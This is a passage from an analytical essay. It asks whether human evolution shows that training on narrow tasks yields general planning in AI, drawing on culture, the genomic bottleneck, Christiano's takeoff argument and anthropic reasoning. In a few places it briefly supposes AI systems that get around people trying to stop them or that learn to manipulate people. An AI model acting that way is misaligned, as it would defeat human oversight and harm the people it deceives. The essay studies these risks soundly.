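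### Learning how to think

The psychologist Cecilia Heyes proposes a larger role for culture in her book *Cognitive Gadgets* (2018). She argues that people learn facts and techniques from others, and also some of the mental skills they use to learn and think. Reading is an uncontroversial example, since nobody is born able to read. Heyes argues that people also learn from others how to imitate, use language and understand other minds. In her view, babies inherit only more modest advantages, such as an interest in faces and voices and a powerful general ability to learn and remember.

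Some of the best evidence comes from Nicaragua. Deaf children in Managua who had no common sign language began going to school together in the late 1970s, and over the following years they created one. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) tested the school's first group of students as adults. They had few signs for thinking and knowing, and were worse than younger signers at predicting what someone with a false belief would do. Two years later they had learned more of these signs and did better. So even understanding that other people can be mistaken seems to depend partly on learning from others how to talk about minds. The same case counts against Heyes on language itself, because the children created a language when they had very little of one to copy.

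People clearly teach some methods of planning, such as writing out the steps of a job or working backwards from a theorem, though planning is not among Heyes's main examples. If she is even partly right, selection produced children who could become general planners, but only with help from others.

In his second conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo asked how Yudkowsky's view of planning fits with people's reliance on culture, given that people raised without it are so bad at pursuing outcomes. Yudkowsky answered that such people plan badly because they grow up as "broken machines", without things in their surroundings that their genes depend on.

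Biology offers a good parallel. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of young kittens closed for the first two or three months. When they opened it, the kittens could barely see with it, because the brain needs light to wire itself up properly. Nobody would say that light taught cats to see. In the same way, a child may need company and language for a planning ability that comes mostly from the genes. (The few known children who grew up in isolation tell us little, since they had usually suffered severe neglect as well.)

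This explains why total isolation is so damaging, but it covers only the parts of culture that children have had for as long as the relevant genes have existed, which excludes recent inventions such as algebra. Ngo then asked instead about ordinary people, whose goals and ways of reasoning have changed greatly since prehistory. Yudkowsky replied that humans think only just well enough to build computers, so they have many quirks that one should not expect in an AI. That may be true, but it does not show how much of a modern person's general planning comes from teaching.

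### Pope's argument

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, the AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) uses culture to argue that human abilities grew suddenly for a reason that has no counterpart in AI development. He therefore rejects Soares's prediction of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general and the methods for keeping it safe stop working.

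In most species, he says, animals learn a great deal during their lives, but that learning disappears when they die. Only a slight change in the species' genes carries over to the next generation. Humans found a way to pass on part of what they had learned. To estimate how much this matters, Pope supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 × 60 × 60 × 24 × 365 × 20 ≈ 1.26 billion updates

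He rounds this to 1.2 billion updates. Natural selection completes one step in the same 20 years. If people pass on one part in 10,000 of what they learn, each generation inherits about 120,000 updates' worth of learning, so culture advances roughly 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution.

The 20 years is reasonable, but the two updates a second and the one part in 10,000 are guesses. Changing the second guess, with everything else the same, gives:

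| Share of learning passed on | Cultural updates per step of selection |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | about 126,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | about 1,260 |
| 1 in 100 million | about 13 |
| 1 in 1 billion | about 1.3 |

Culture would therefore still be faster even if the guess were thousands of times too high. The estimate also assumes that one update in one brain is worth as much as one generation of selection. Pope considers this conservative, since brains probably learn more efficiently than evolution does. But selection changes many genes across a whole population at once, and most of a brain's learning repeats what every other brain learns, such as how to walk. Nobody knows how to convert brain updates into generations of selection. It still seems safe to say that culture is much faster, because people went from the first farms to spaceflight in fewer than 500 generations, but the figure of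 100,000 adds little to that evidence.

Pope's claim about generality matters more for the argument from narrow tasks. He says that human breadth came from people expanding and improving the "training data" available to each generation, a process he says we sometimes call science, rather than from a small change to the brain. On this account, a mathematician who has spent twenty years practising mathematics with good teachers and books is a case of broad training producing broad ability, not of a single leap from making handaxes to proving theorems.

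However, each field had people who worked in it before there was anyone to teach it. Culture made each step smaller by letting people start where others had stopped, but the first person to prove something about triangles still had to go beyond what anyone had taught. Humans as a whole transferred their abilities from foraging to mathematics in many steps, each taken by individual people.

### Did animals already pass on what they learned?

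Jan Kulveit, another AI researcher, thinks Pope's history is somewhere between speculative and wrong. Animals pass things on in many ways besides genes. Young animals imitate their parents, some parents teach, and beavers leave dams behind. In monkeys, about 10% of the neurons in two areas of the brain respond both when the monkey does something and when it sees another do the same, which seems useful for copying. If animals could already pass on learning, and doing so was as valuable as Pope says, it is odd that they got almost none of the benefit.

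Experiments published since Kulveit replied strengthen this part of his case. In 2024 Alice Bridges and colleagues gave bumblebees a box that took two steps to open, with a reward only after the second. No bee worked it out alone, and the researchers could train demonstrators only by adding a temporary reward for the first step. Yet a third of the untrained bees learned both steps from a demonstrator, without a reward for the first.

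Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 66 chimpanzees in two groups, also in 2024. For three months the chimpanzees had a puzzle box and everything they needed to open it, but none succeeded. The researchers then taught one chimpanzee in each group to open it, and 14 others learned the skill. The same year, Cassandra Gunasekaram and colleagues compared the genes and tool use of wild chimpanzee populations. They found that populations linked by past migration tended to share the most complex tool use, in which an animal uses several tools in sequence. This suggests that the techniques spread from group to group, and perhaps that chimpanzees built them up from simpler ones.

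These animals can learn things from others that they did not discover themselves, which many researchers had thought only humans could do. But people had to introduce the skill to the bees and the captive chimpanzees. Thomas Morgan and Marcus Feldman argued in 2024 that other species also have cumulative culture, but that human culture is special because it is open-ended. Animal traditions improve for a while and then stop, whereas human traditions keep expanding into new areas.

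Kulveit suggests that the important event may have been when ideas began to spread faster than people forgot them. Suppose each person who knows a technique passes it on to an average of 0.9 people in the next generation. After 20 generations, the number who know it falls to about 12% of the original. If the average is 1.1, the number grows nearly sevenfold. Small differences in the ability to teach or copy could therefore produce very different cultures, so the large difference between human and chimpanzee culture need not reflect an equally large difference in intelligence.

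Kulveit also warns against using the traits of modern people to infer what made human abilities take off. Chihuahuas are much tamer than wolves, but that difference doesn't explain why their ancestors became pets. Likewise, the human gift for learning from others may be partly a result of living with culture for thousands of generations. One reader objected that the animal channels Kulveit lists are far weaker than speech, and that imitation shows how to do something without showing why it works. That is a fair objection to the list, but Kulveit's main conclusion doesn't depend on it. Pope's argument requires us to understand why human abilities took off, and Kulveit thinks we don't understand that.

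### Would culture alone have been enough?

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, gave a different reply in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He asks readers to imagine that human abilities had grown slowly and steadily over millions of years. People would surely have taken that as some reason to expect AI to develop steadily too. If so, the actual sudden rise must be some evidence against steady AI development.

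Pope answered that such a world is almost impossible and that, given culture, a sudden rise was nearly certain anyway. This is a point about probability. Evidence favours a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if true ÷ chance of the evidence if false)

Suppose we start with even odds on the hypothesis that powerful learning systems in general tend to become suddenly more capable. If a sudden human rise was almost certain whether the hypothesis is true or culture alone was responsible, the odds stay even. But if the rise was almost certain under the hypothesis and had only a 50% chance under culture alone, the probability of the hypothesis increases from 50% to about 67%. Pope's argument therefore requires the chance under culture alone to be close to 100%. Kulveit's doubts make it hard to be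 that confident, so the human case is probably still some evidence for the hypothesis, although weaker than Soares treats it.

Mowshowitz's reply also questions whether AI lacks a counterpart to culture. Pope described two ways AI might still advance very fast. AIs could help with AI research, or they could look for new training data that makes them more capable. Mowshowitz compares the first to people working out how to teach other people, and the second to parents and teachers preparing lessons for children. He adds that if human generality came from this kind of support, and not from a special brain, that is a reason to expect AIs to become more general too. Pope sees little similarity in the first case and a moderate amount in the second. Neither view supports the claim that narrow training is enough, because the learner's training gets broader in both of Mowshowitz's comparisons.

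### The same brains without science

An animal can benefit from culture only if its brain can make use of it. In 1931 the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg took in a young chimpanzee called Gua and raised her for nine months alongside their baby son, Donald. She learned to respond to many spoken phrases and managed some physical tasks sooner than he did, but she never learned to talk. Donald began to copy her food barks. Apes that have spent much longer with people and had much more training have not learned algebra.

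But a human brain is not enough by itself. *Homo sapiens* existed for nearly 300,000 years before modern science, and for some 200,000 of those years people were apparently capable of learning it. According to genetic evidence, the deepest split among living human populations goes back more than 200,000 years, and people from all of these populations can learn mathematics and science. The simplest explanation is that their common ancestors could have learned these things too if someone had taught them, although later mixing between the populations might also have spread the ability. Early skulls are not quite modern in shape, which could mean that the necessary brain evolved late, but the genetic evidence makes this less likely.

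Culture's contribution to human generality therefore can't easily be separated from the evolved brain's, because each depends on the other. The evidence does make the argument's third premise look incomplete. That premise attributes general planning to hard tasks and a simple search that kept whatever worked. Those may have produced a brain that could plan in almost any field after learning about it, but the knowledge, and probably some of the methods of thought, came from other people. The second premise still holds if "general planning" means this capacity to learn, but not if it means that selection equipped each person to plan well in fields nobody had taught them about.

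### What a language model inherits

Early humans had little to gain from learning better from others until others knew more worth learning, and little such knowledge could build up while people were bad at passing it on. A language model does not face this problem because its training begins with text from thousands of years of human culture. It can become competent in many fields because people have already written about them, whether or not hard tasks and a simple search would have been enough to make it general.

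Such a model might borrow plans without being much of a planner. Many people have written about moving abroad with a cat, so a model can assemble a good plan (vaccination, microchip, paperwork, a carrier the cat is used to) without predicting what would happen if the owner skipped a step. It would be using a method it didn't understand, as someone can follow a recipe for manioc without knowing that it removes cyanide. It could look like a general planner on familiar problems but fail on one that nobody had written about. It would also be less likely to find a new way around people trying to stop it.

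The other possibility is that the model learns to plan from human writing. Engineers' logs, chess commentaries and detective stories all show people working out what to do. If the problem in the text is new, the surest way to predict the next line is to work out which plan would succeed. In the dialogue, Yudkowsky makes a similar argument about proposals to rely on an AI that only predicts text. He argues that predicting text about deep reasoning well still requires general abilities. Heyes's theory makes this more plausible, because if children learn thinking skills from other people, a model might learn them from written examples. But writers leave out most of what they thought and nearly all of what they saw, so the model would be learning from incomplete examples.

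A model could borrow ready-made solutions and plan only when none works. Further training on tasks with automatic checks presumably pushes it towards planning, at least when no borrowed solution passes the check.

An AI that learns only from formal proofs and its own practice, like the theorem-prover Ngo imagined, would learn nothing from culture about people, money or machines. If culture supplied much of human breadth, then human evolution gives less reason than Yudkowsky suggests to expect this AI to generalise from proofs to manipulating people. Developers could lose that safety advantage by starting from a model already trained on what people have written about each other.

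## How natural selection differs from training a network

A language model learns human culture from its training text, whereas a child has to learn it from other people, because genes don't carry culture and the genome is too small to hold even a full plan of the brain. This is one of several differences between natural selection and network training that bear on premises 3 and 4, because network training may lack any other biological factors that pushed our ancestors towards planning.

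### A genome too small for a brain

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, and the whole genome holds about 6 billion bits, or less than a gigabyte. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, compared this with a brain of about 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Naming the neuron at the far end of a connection takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits, so a complete list of connections would need

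10¹⁴ × 37 = 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. The roundworm *C. elegans*, by contrast, has a genome that holds about 200 million bits, and Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* that a wiring table for its 302 neurons needs at most about 90,000 bits. The worm's genes have room to specify every connection, and worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring. Human genes can only carry rules for growing a brain. Zador calls this limit the genomic bottleneck.

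The town with fifty places shows why the bottleneck might favour planning. A notebook with room for 100 lines could hold the town's 100 stretches of road, but not its 2,450 lists of turns. Genes also have to work for people born in other towns, so they can't usefully hold the map either. They might have room for a way of learning maps and finding paths through them. Young rats seem to inherit at least the ability to learn maps. The first time they explore outside the nest, cells in a brain region called the hippocampus begin to respond to particular places, and the cells form a new map for each new environment.

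A tight limit can also stop a learner from picking up accidental patterns. Zador gives the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The simple rule 2n predicts that 10 comes next. But the rule

2n + (4/3)(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)(n − 4)

fits the same four numbers perfectly and predicts 42. A learner with room only for simple rules can't make this mistake.

However, a compact rule need not be a rule for learning. A foal walks within hours, and spiders hatch ready to hunt. Closely related species of deer mice dig different burrows, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of the other species still digs like its biological parents. Zador thinks that most animal behaviour is innate. An animal that is nearly competent at birth will usually outcompete one that needs a month of practice to reach the same level. Learning is worth the delay when conditions change too fast for genes to keep up, or when it leads to better performance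 in the end. A fruit-eater can inherit a tendency to look for trees, but it has to learn where the groves are. The genome was too small to store most answers, but our ancestors' surroundings also had to vary before learning was worth much.

Our ancestors might have been able to evolve a larger genome, but that would hardly have removed the bottleneck. The marbled lungfish has a genome more than 40 times as large as ours, and Zador takes such differences as a hint that a small genome could be an advantage. But a human genome as large as the lungfish's would still be about 15,000 times too small to hold the list of connections.

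### Artificial genomes

Shuvaev and colleagues tried this on artificial networks. They trained a network on a task, then trained a much smaller "genomic" network to approximate its weights, using only labels for the two neurons that each connection joins. They trained the large network again, starting from the approximate weights, and repeated the cycle. Finally, they used the small network to generate the large one and tested the result before any further training.

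| Task | Compression | Before any learning | On a related task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% right (98% for a fully trained network) | Learned to sort pictures of clothing slightly more slowly than a network with random weights |
| Sorting colour photographs | 92-fold | 76% right (89% when fully trained) | Learned to read house numbers as fast as a network that started with all the original weights |
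| Making a simulated cheetah run | 4.9-fold | Nearly as good as a fully trained network | Adapted faster to gravity 50% stronger |

Ordinary training often produced networks that made the cheetah tumble along on its head or slide on its back, while the compressed networks made it run normally. When gravity increased, the tumbling networks first had to unlearn this way of moving. On the harder tasks, compression seems to have kept the more reusable parts of a solution. The compressed networks trained on photographs started ahead but then improved at the usual rate, so compression didn't make them better learners.

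Other researchers have compressed the rules by which a network learns. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Decomposed Plasticity Rules for Information-Bottlenecked Meta-Learning*, evolved agents to navigate random mazes. Each agent started with random connections, and inherited rules changed them as it explored. Such rules usually need about four inherited numbers for every connection. Wang and colleagues attached the numbers to neurons instead, so a layer joining 100 neurons to 100 others needs 800 numbers rather than 40,000. In very difficult mazes, agents with 1,300 inherited numbers did better than a rival design with more than 20,000.

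Palm, Najarro and Risi (2020), in *Testing the Genomic Bottleneck Hypothesis in Hebbian Meta-Learning*, expected a similar benefit from making many connections share a few learning rules. Their simulated four-legged robots with shared rules barely moved, whereas robots with a separate rule for each connection covered an average distance of 928. The search method was probably the cause, because a different optimisation method raised the shared-rule robots' distance to 555. Palm and colleagues also report that Pedersen and Risi merged similar rules step by step and got better generalisation from fewer rules.

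Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, used a small network to generate the links between the modules of a larger one. As the task grew harder, the number of parameters they had to train stayed almost constant, and networks with small modules became better at tolerating random changes to their connections. The tasks required the networks only to remember strings of ones and zeros.

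These experiments moderately support the idea that a bottleneck favours solutions a learner can reuse, but they don't test whether it favours planning. Shuvaev and colleagues also used gradient descent at both levels and fed what each network had learned back into its "genes", which they acknowledge is biologically unrealistic.

### What Yudkowsky conceded

In his first conversation with Yudkowsky, Ngo argued that because of the genetic bottleneck, each person has to relearn what their parents already knew about the world, and that with a looser bottleneck people would have been much worse at new tasks. Yudkowsky agreed. Ngo added that the bottleneck had made humans more "agentic", by which he roughly meant more inclined to pursue large goals over long periods. Yudkowsky called that indisputable. Later that day, he listed the lack of anything like the genetic bottleneck as one reason a theorem-prover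 might generalise more slowly.

This is a large concession, because premise 3 includes only hard tasks and a simple search, not the bottleneck of a small genome. Our ancestors never faced hard tasks without that bottleneck, so the human case can't show that hard tasks alone would have been enough to produce general planning. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck. It adjusts every weight of the network that does the task, which leaves far more room to store answers.

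Yudkowsky still accepts the argument from shared subproblems, because even a large network can't memorise everything. Suppose a network has 100 billion parameters of 16 bits each and trains on 10 trillion words. It has 1.6 trillion bits of storage, or 0.16 bits per word, so it can't keep a copy of the text. Storing a pattern that helps with thousands of passages is more useful than storing a single passage. And if every training problem is new, stored answers are of little use whatever the network's capacity. The conclusion therefore depends on whether the tasks exceed what the network can memorise. They may for a model that trains on a constant supply of new programming problems, but this is less likely for a large network that repeatedly sees the same limited set.

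### Separate training runs

Natural selection changes the genes that build a brain, but never adjusts the brain while it is working. Each brain learns for some decades and then dies. Zador describes this as two nested loops, with evolution outside and learning inside. Gradient descent directly changes the weights that compute a network's output, and each step starts from the weights left by the last one. Zador suggests that supervised learning might as well be called "supervised evolution", since it has to do the job of both loops.

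Natural selection can't supply answers that change from one lifetime to the next, such as where to hunt this year. It can only improve how each individual finds those answers. Gradient descent can store the answers directly in a network's weights. Other things being equal, this difference makes general planning less likely in a network than it was in our ancestors.

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope also concludes that ancient and modern humans are separate training runs of roughly the same system, because a modern person's brain starts afresh and learns from the modern world from birth. No brain trained on the savannah and then moved to the city, though people often talk as if humans did this. Pope makes this point about goals, to argue that people's indifference to their genetic fitness is no guide to what AIs will want. It also applies to planning, since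 a mathematician who has never made a handaxe isn't transferring a skill from toolmaking to mathematics.

A comparable test in AI would be to train a network on toolmaking, throw away its weights, and train a new network of the same design on mathematics. If the second network did well, that would show that the design works for many things, but not that the first network could prove theorems. Yudkowsky's prediction about theorem-provers concerns a single trained network that applies its ability to a new field, so the history of our species is weaker support for it than it first appears.

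Human evolution still offers some support for the claim that narrow training produces general planning. Selection on ancestral tasks surprisingly produced a learner that can also do mathematics. Adults also take up fields they did not encounter as children, and they do so within one lifetime, which corresponds to a single training run, though usually after years of schooling.

Pope thinks no sensible developer would repeat the evolutionary set-up, which would mean building an inner learner whose measure of success leaves out human values, giving it billions of times as much optimisation as the outer process, and letting it run unsupervised. He thinks this would also be a very inefficient way to make a capable AI. Model Agnostic Meta Learning, a well-known method of training networks to learn, used 10 to 40 times as much extra computation on its inner loop. Later researchers removed nearly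 all of it and got about the same performance.

### Learning within a prompt

A language model can still learn after its training ends, in a limited sense. Given a few words of an invented language with their translations, it may work out how the language forms plurals and apply the rule to another word. Wang and colleagues treat this as a kind of inner loop. Training is the outer loop and sets the weights. In the inner loop, the model adapts by updating its memory of what it has read. Unless something saves the conversation, the model loses what it learned there, much as an animal's learning disappears when it dies.

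This restores the two levels without the bottleneck. The model already has an enormous amount of knowledge in its weights when it receives a prompt, so it seldom has to start from nothing. The inner loop also has little memory. In a recurrent network, an older design that reads its input one item at a time, 1,000 units have only 1,000 changing values in memory but up to a million fixed connections. Wang and colleagues suspect that this is why such learners do worse over long lifetimes. In the design behind most current language models, memory grows with the length of the prompt, but even a very long prompt is tiny compared with the training text.

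Reinforcement learning on long tasks comes closer to the evolutionary pattern. Suppose a model has to repair a program it has never seen. It runs a test, reads the error message, revises its guess about the cause and tries again. At the end it gets a single score. Because each program has a different fault, rewarding any one repair helps little, and training on thousands of programs mostly strengthens ways of finding faults. Each attempt resembles a short life, and the score resembles fitness. But the same weights carry over to the next attempt, along with any memorised trick that happened to help.

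Two levels are not enough for generality either. *Born to Learn* (2017), a review of evolved networks that can learn, warns that apparent learning may only be a switch between fixed behaviours. In a T-shaped maze with food at one end of the crossbar, a network can evolve to try the left and go right if it finds nothing, but it would have no behaviour for a third arm. According to the review, evolving general learners will probably require rich environments with many uncertain problems of varying complexity.

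Palm and colleagues tested robots on an unfamiliar body with front legs 50% longer than normal. Robots that learned as they moved averaged a distance of 364, while robots with fixed weights averaged 202, though results in both groups varied widely. On three of the four training bodies, the robots with fixed weights did better. The ability to learn seems to have helped robots cope with an unfamiliar body but made them somewhat worse on familiar ones. A developer who tests only on familiar tasks would have little reason to prefer the robots that learn.

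### What selection rewarded, and when

Christiano thinks human evolution looks abrupt because selection pressures changed. Chimpanzees were mostly not selected for making technology, doing science or accumulating culture. These abilities overlap only slightly with what a chimpanzee has to do, so there might be a simple change that would make chimpanzees much better at them but that selection never favoured. When conditions changed in our own lineage and selection began to favour these abilities, they improved quickly. Christiano adds that selection acts mainly on individuals, who gain almost nothing from passing knowledge to the next generation, even though their group gains a great deal.

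Developers, by contrast, want useful AI all along, so Christiano expects them to find such improvements as they go. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the debate, compares human evolution to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it sets one up, sales jump from almost nothing to millions. A company that had been trying to sell from the start would have grown more steadily.

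Christiano's argument is mainly about the speed of AI progress, but it also applies to narrow training. If he is right, selection at some point began to reward technology and culture, and from then on humans were partly trained for the abilities that now seem surprising. Human generality would then be less of a by-product. But AI would be more likely to become general, because developers want systems useful in many fields and will train for that directly.

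Yudkowsky accepted part of this. He said that neither chimpanzees nor humans were optimised for generality, that humans "just wandered into a sufficiently general part of the space", and that AI might follow a different curve because people do aim for generality. But he maintained that selection on ancestral tasks had been enough to produce generality in humans, once people added better methods of thinking that needed no new brain structures. This leaves open whether a network would become general without people deliberately aiming for that.

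In 2020 Ngo examined Christiano's argument in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. He broke it into two claims and gave a rough credence for each:

- Simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture (50%).
- People will continually pursue all the simple but powerful improvements to their AIs (30%).

Christiano needs both. If the claims were independent, which Ngo doesn't assume, the chance that both are true would be only 15%.

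On the first claim, Ngo considered three reasons why other animals lack advanced culture. He gave a 40% probability to the possibility that cultural skills aren't very useful until a species has better general and social abilities. Small improvements in copying can make a skill survive many more copies. If each learner has a 90% chance of copying a skill correctly, a chain of copies lasts 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 steps on average before one goes wrong. At 95% it lasts 20 steps. Culture might therefore suddenly become much more valuable to an animal that got slightly better at copying, even if selection had been favouring culture the whole time.

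Ngo gave a 45% probability to the explanation that best fits Christiano's view, in which cultural skills would be useful but selection doesn't directly favour them. For example, the ability to speak doesn't help an animal that has nobody to talk to, and listeners need some protection against lies. Ngo thought this explanation had a problem, because chimpanzees help each other in other ways, and language could have started among relatives, as helping behaviour often does. He gave the remaining 15% to the possibility that cultural skills are too complex for animals without better general and social abilities. A human baby's ability to learn language, for instance, may depend on much that evolved earlier.

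Ngo was more doubtful about the second claim, because researchers also overlook simple ideas. AI researchers neglected neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized them in *Perceptrons*. Ngo also doubted that anyone who had never seen an animal learn from others would have predicted how much chimpanzees could gain from it.

Ngo's most relevant objection is that developers may be unable to train for what they want, because general usefulness is hard to score. They might instead train on the most easily measured tasks that seem to need intelligence and hope that the skills generalise, as he thought had happened with GPT-3. For example, developers who wanted an AI to manage a hospital might train it on proofs and code, because a computer can check a proof in seconds but nobody can quickly check whether an AI would run a hospital well for ten years. AI training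 would then resemble human evolution more than Christiano allows, because the general ability would again have to come from training on something else. Ngo concluded that Christiano's argument was plausible but far from fully convincing.

### Energy and bodies

Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so our ancestors had to find enough food every day to support both stored knowledge and thought. A developer also pays for each step an AI takes when it plans, but can buy far more memory than would fit in a skull. This probably favours memorised answers over planning in AI, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

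Our ancestors also had to keep their bodies alive. In the dialogue, Ngo pointed out that humans evolved where "we had to run around surviving all day", not solve mathematics problems, and Yudkowsky agreed. An animal that is good at finding food but can't escape a leopard leaves few descendants. An AI doesn't need such a range of abilities because, as Ngo observed in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, people can fill in for the ones it lacks.

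In the dialogue, Ngo gave the example of self-modelling, which he thought was built deeply into nearly every organism but would be very hard for an AI to acquire without strong optimisation for it. Yudkowsky thought an AI might easily acquire it during training if it were even slightly useful. How useful a self-model is depends on the job. A system that checks proofs has little use for one, but a system that works on a company's computers for several days has to keep track of what it has already done, what it can change and how much time it has left.

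### An arms race between minds

In Yudkowsky's sketch of human evolution, outwitting other people eventually did more than toolmaking to make our ancestors general. As people get cleverer, they become harder to outwit, while cracking a nut stays about as hard as before.

If Ann hides food under the nearest log, Ben can learn to look there. Ann would then do better to predict where Ben will look and hide the food elsewhere, and Ben would do better to predict Ann's prediction. Over many generations, selection might favour each further step. In Yudkowsky's account, people could then apply the same ability to their own thinking.

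Biologists have proposed similar causes. *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races*, published in 2005, argues that the need to solve social problems under particular ecological conditions explains human intelligence more convincingly than hunting and variable climates do. It gives arms races between coalitions an important role. But the evidence on brain size remains divided between social and ecological causes, and arms races between individuals didn't produce stable, human-sized brains in González-Forero and Gardner's simulation.

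Work on games also gives some reason for doubt, since there an arms race can produce great skill without breadth. AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft at a very high level, improved largely by competing against other versions of itself, which got better as it did. Yet Palm and colleagues point out that an AlphaStar agent trained to play one of the game's "races", or sides, can't play another, although the tasks are very similar. Human rivals might have had a different effect because they could compete over anything, including food, friends, reputation and weapons.

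An AI that trains alone on formal proofs has no rival to model. A language model has more reason to model people, because it has to predict what they write. One that negotiates with other AIs, or gets high scores by persuading a human grader, faces a problem closer to Ann's.

### How the differences compare

These differences leave premise 3 incomplete. Hard tasks and a search that keeps whatever works probably helped produce general planning, but the bottleneck, the fresh start in each generation and perhaps competition with rivals also favoured it. Premise 4 is most plausible for AIs that learn by reinforcement on a wide variety of long, unfamiliar tasks, and least plausible for a large network that can memorise most of what its training requires. The table compares AI with our ancestors, assuming equally hard tasks.

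| Difference | Effect on general planning in AI | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| No small genome to limit what training can store | Less likely, especially when the network can memorise its tasks | Strong for the size of the human bottleneck, moderate for its effect on transfer, none directly on planning |
| Training changes the working network itself | Less likely, though learning within a prompt and reinforcement learning on varied tasks reduce the difference | Strong that the processes differ, weak on the effect |
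| Developers aim for usefulness throughout | More likely, but on purpose and not as a by-product | Moderate, since measurable tasks may be poor substitutes for general usefulness |
| Memory is cheap compared with brain tissue | Less likely | Weak |
| No body to keep alive | Less likely for systems that only answer questions, with a smaller difference for those that act over days | Weak |
| Often no rivals that improve at the same time | Less likely for AIs that train alone, with little difference for those that compete with people or other AIs | Weak, since the human arms race is disputed and AlphaStar stayed specialised |

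## What can one successful lineage show?

Yudkowsky's claim about what training produces "by default" concerns how often something happens, and humans are a single case. Selection has shaped millions of animal species, including spiders that build webs, beavers that build dams and chimpanzees that fish for termites, but only one that builds spacecraft. On a simple count, selection on limited tasks normally produces an animal that does those tasks well and not much else.

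Most of these species are weak evidence against Yudkowsky, because his claim covers only demanding tasks. A spider can build a web by something close to a fixed recipe, so nobody should expect selection for web-building to produce a planner. Chimpanzees are harder for his claim to explain. They share our ancestry up to the split six million years ago and have been evolving for just as long since. They also live by finding food, using tools, raising young and dealing with rivals and allies. Yudkowsky sees little outward sign that our ancestors faced a much wider range of environments than chimpanzees did. If he is right, much the same training produced a general planner in one lineage but not in the other. If hominin life was far more demanding, chimpanzees are no counterexample, but then anyone who applies the human case to AI has to identify what made hominin life different.

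In *Is "human-level intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, Yudkowsky and Soares emphasise how large the gap is between humans and chimpanzees. Chimpanzees don't write at all, let alone write bad science papers. Yudkowsky and Soares infer that our ancestors crossed some threshold after the two lineages split. A sharp threshold makes the human result more impressive, but it also means we have only one example of a lineage crossing it.

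### Creatures who ask the question

That one example is also a biased sample. Any lineage able to ask about its origins must already have succeeded, so we were bound to find a success in our own past.

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, examine how this affects the argument that engineers can build human-level AI because blind evolution produced human intelligence. Under one hypothesis, Non-hard Intelligence, brains can improve in small steps all the way to the human level, and most planets with life eventually have intelligent inhabitants. Under the other, Hard Intelligence, evolution needs extraordinary luck and succeeds on one planet with life in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. Either way, every civilisation that studies its own history will find that evolution produced it. This is an observer selection effect, because planets where evolution failed to produce intelligence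 have no one to observe the failure.

How much our existence shows depends on the rule we use to reason about it, and philosophers disagree about which rule to use. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, you should reason as if you were picked at random from a group of observers, such as all evolved intelligent beings. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, your existence is also evidence for hypotheses under which more observers like you exist.

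Shulman and Bostrom illustrate the difference with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in numbered rooms. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms. On self-sampling, waking there was certain after heads and had a 1% chance after tails, so heads is now a hundred times as likely as tails. On self-indication, tails started out a hundred times as likely as heads because it creates a hundred times as many people. Your room number exactly cancels that advantage, so the two are now equally likely.

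Under self-sampling, our existence favours neither Hard nor Non-hard Intelligence, because in both cases all evolved intelligent beings come from planets where intelligence evolved. Under self-indication, our existence favours Non-hard Intelligence by a factor of about 10¹⁰⁰⁰, enough to overwhelm almost any biological evidence to the contrary. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that some people will object to drawing such a strong conclusion from so little observation. Self-indication also implies that anyone who gives even a tiny probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us should become certain of it.

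Even Non-hard Intelligence is a much weaker claim than the one Yudkowsky needs. Suppose that general planning arises in one lineage in a million and that a typical living planet has three million lineages. About 95% of such planets would then produce at least one general planner, so Non-hard Intelligence would be true even though general planning was extremely rare among lineages. That might be enough to show that engineers can build a general planner, but it wouldn't show that training usually produces one.

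### Twenty lineages without spacecraft

We can calculate what the other lineages add to the evidence. Suppose general planning arises in either half of all suitable lineages (Common) or one in a thousand (Rare), and that we initially consider the two hypotheses equally likely.

Under the self-sampling assumption, the success of our own lineage leaves the odds even. Under the self-indication assumption, the odds become 500 to 1 in favour of the Common hypothesis, because it predicts 0.5/0.001 = 500 times as many lineages that can ask the question.

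Now suppose that biologists agree on twenty other suitable lineages with large brains, none of which has developed technology. If lineages succeed or fail independently, the chance of twenty failures is

- 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million, if Common is true
- 0.999²⁰, or about 98%, if Rare is true

This favours Rare by about a million to one. Self-indication reduces the ratio to about 2,000 to 1, which still favours Rare. The two rules differ, however, on how rare general planning might be. With one success and twenty failures, the best-fitting rate under self-indication is 1 in 21, the same as the observed proportion of successes. Under self-sampling, the success doesn't count as evidence, and the twenty failures alone can hardly distinguish a rate of one in a thousand from one in a billion.

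However, the calculation wrongly treats the twenty failures as separate trials. *Paleontological Tests* (2007) argues that animals whose brains grew in parallel had already shared about 3.5 billion years of evolution, which limited how they could evolve afterwards. The paper uses this to argue against a universal pressure towards intelligence, but shared ancestry also makes the failures less informative. If apes, elephants and dolphins inherited the same obstacle from an early mammal, their failures are closer to one trial than to three.

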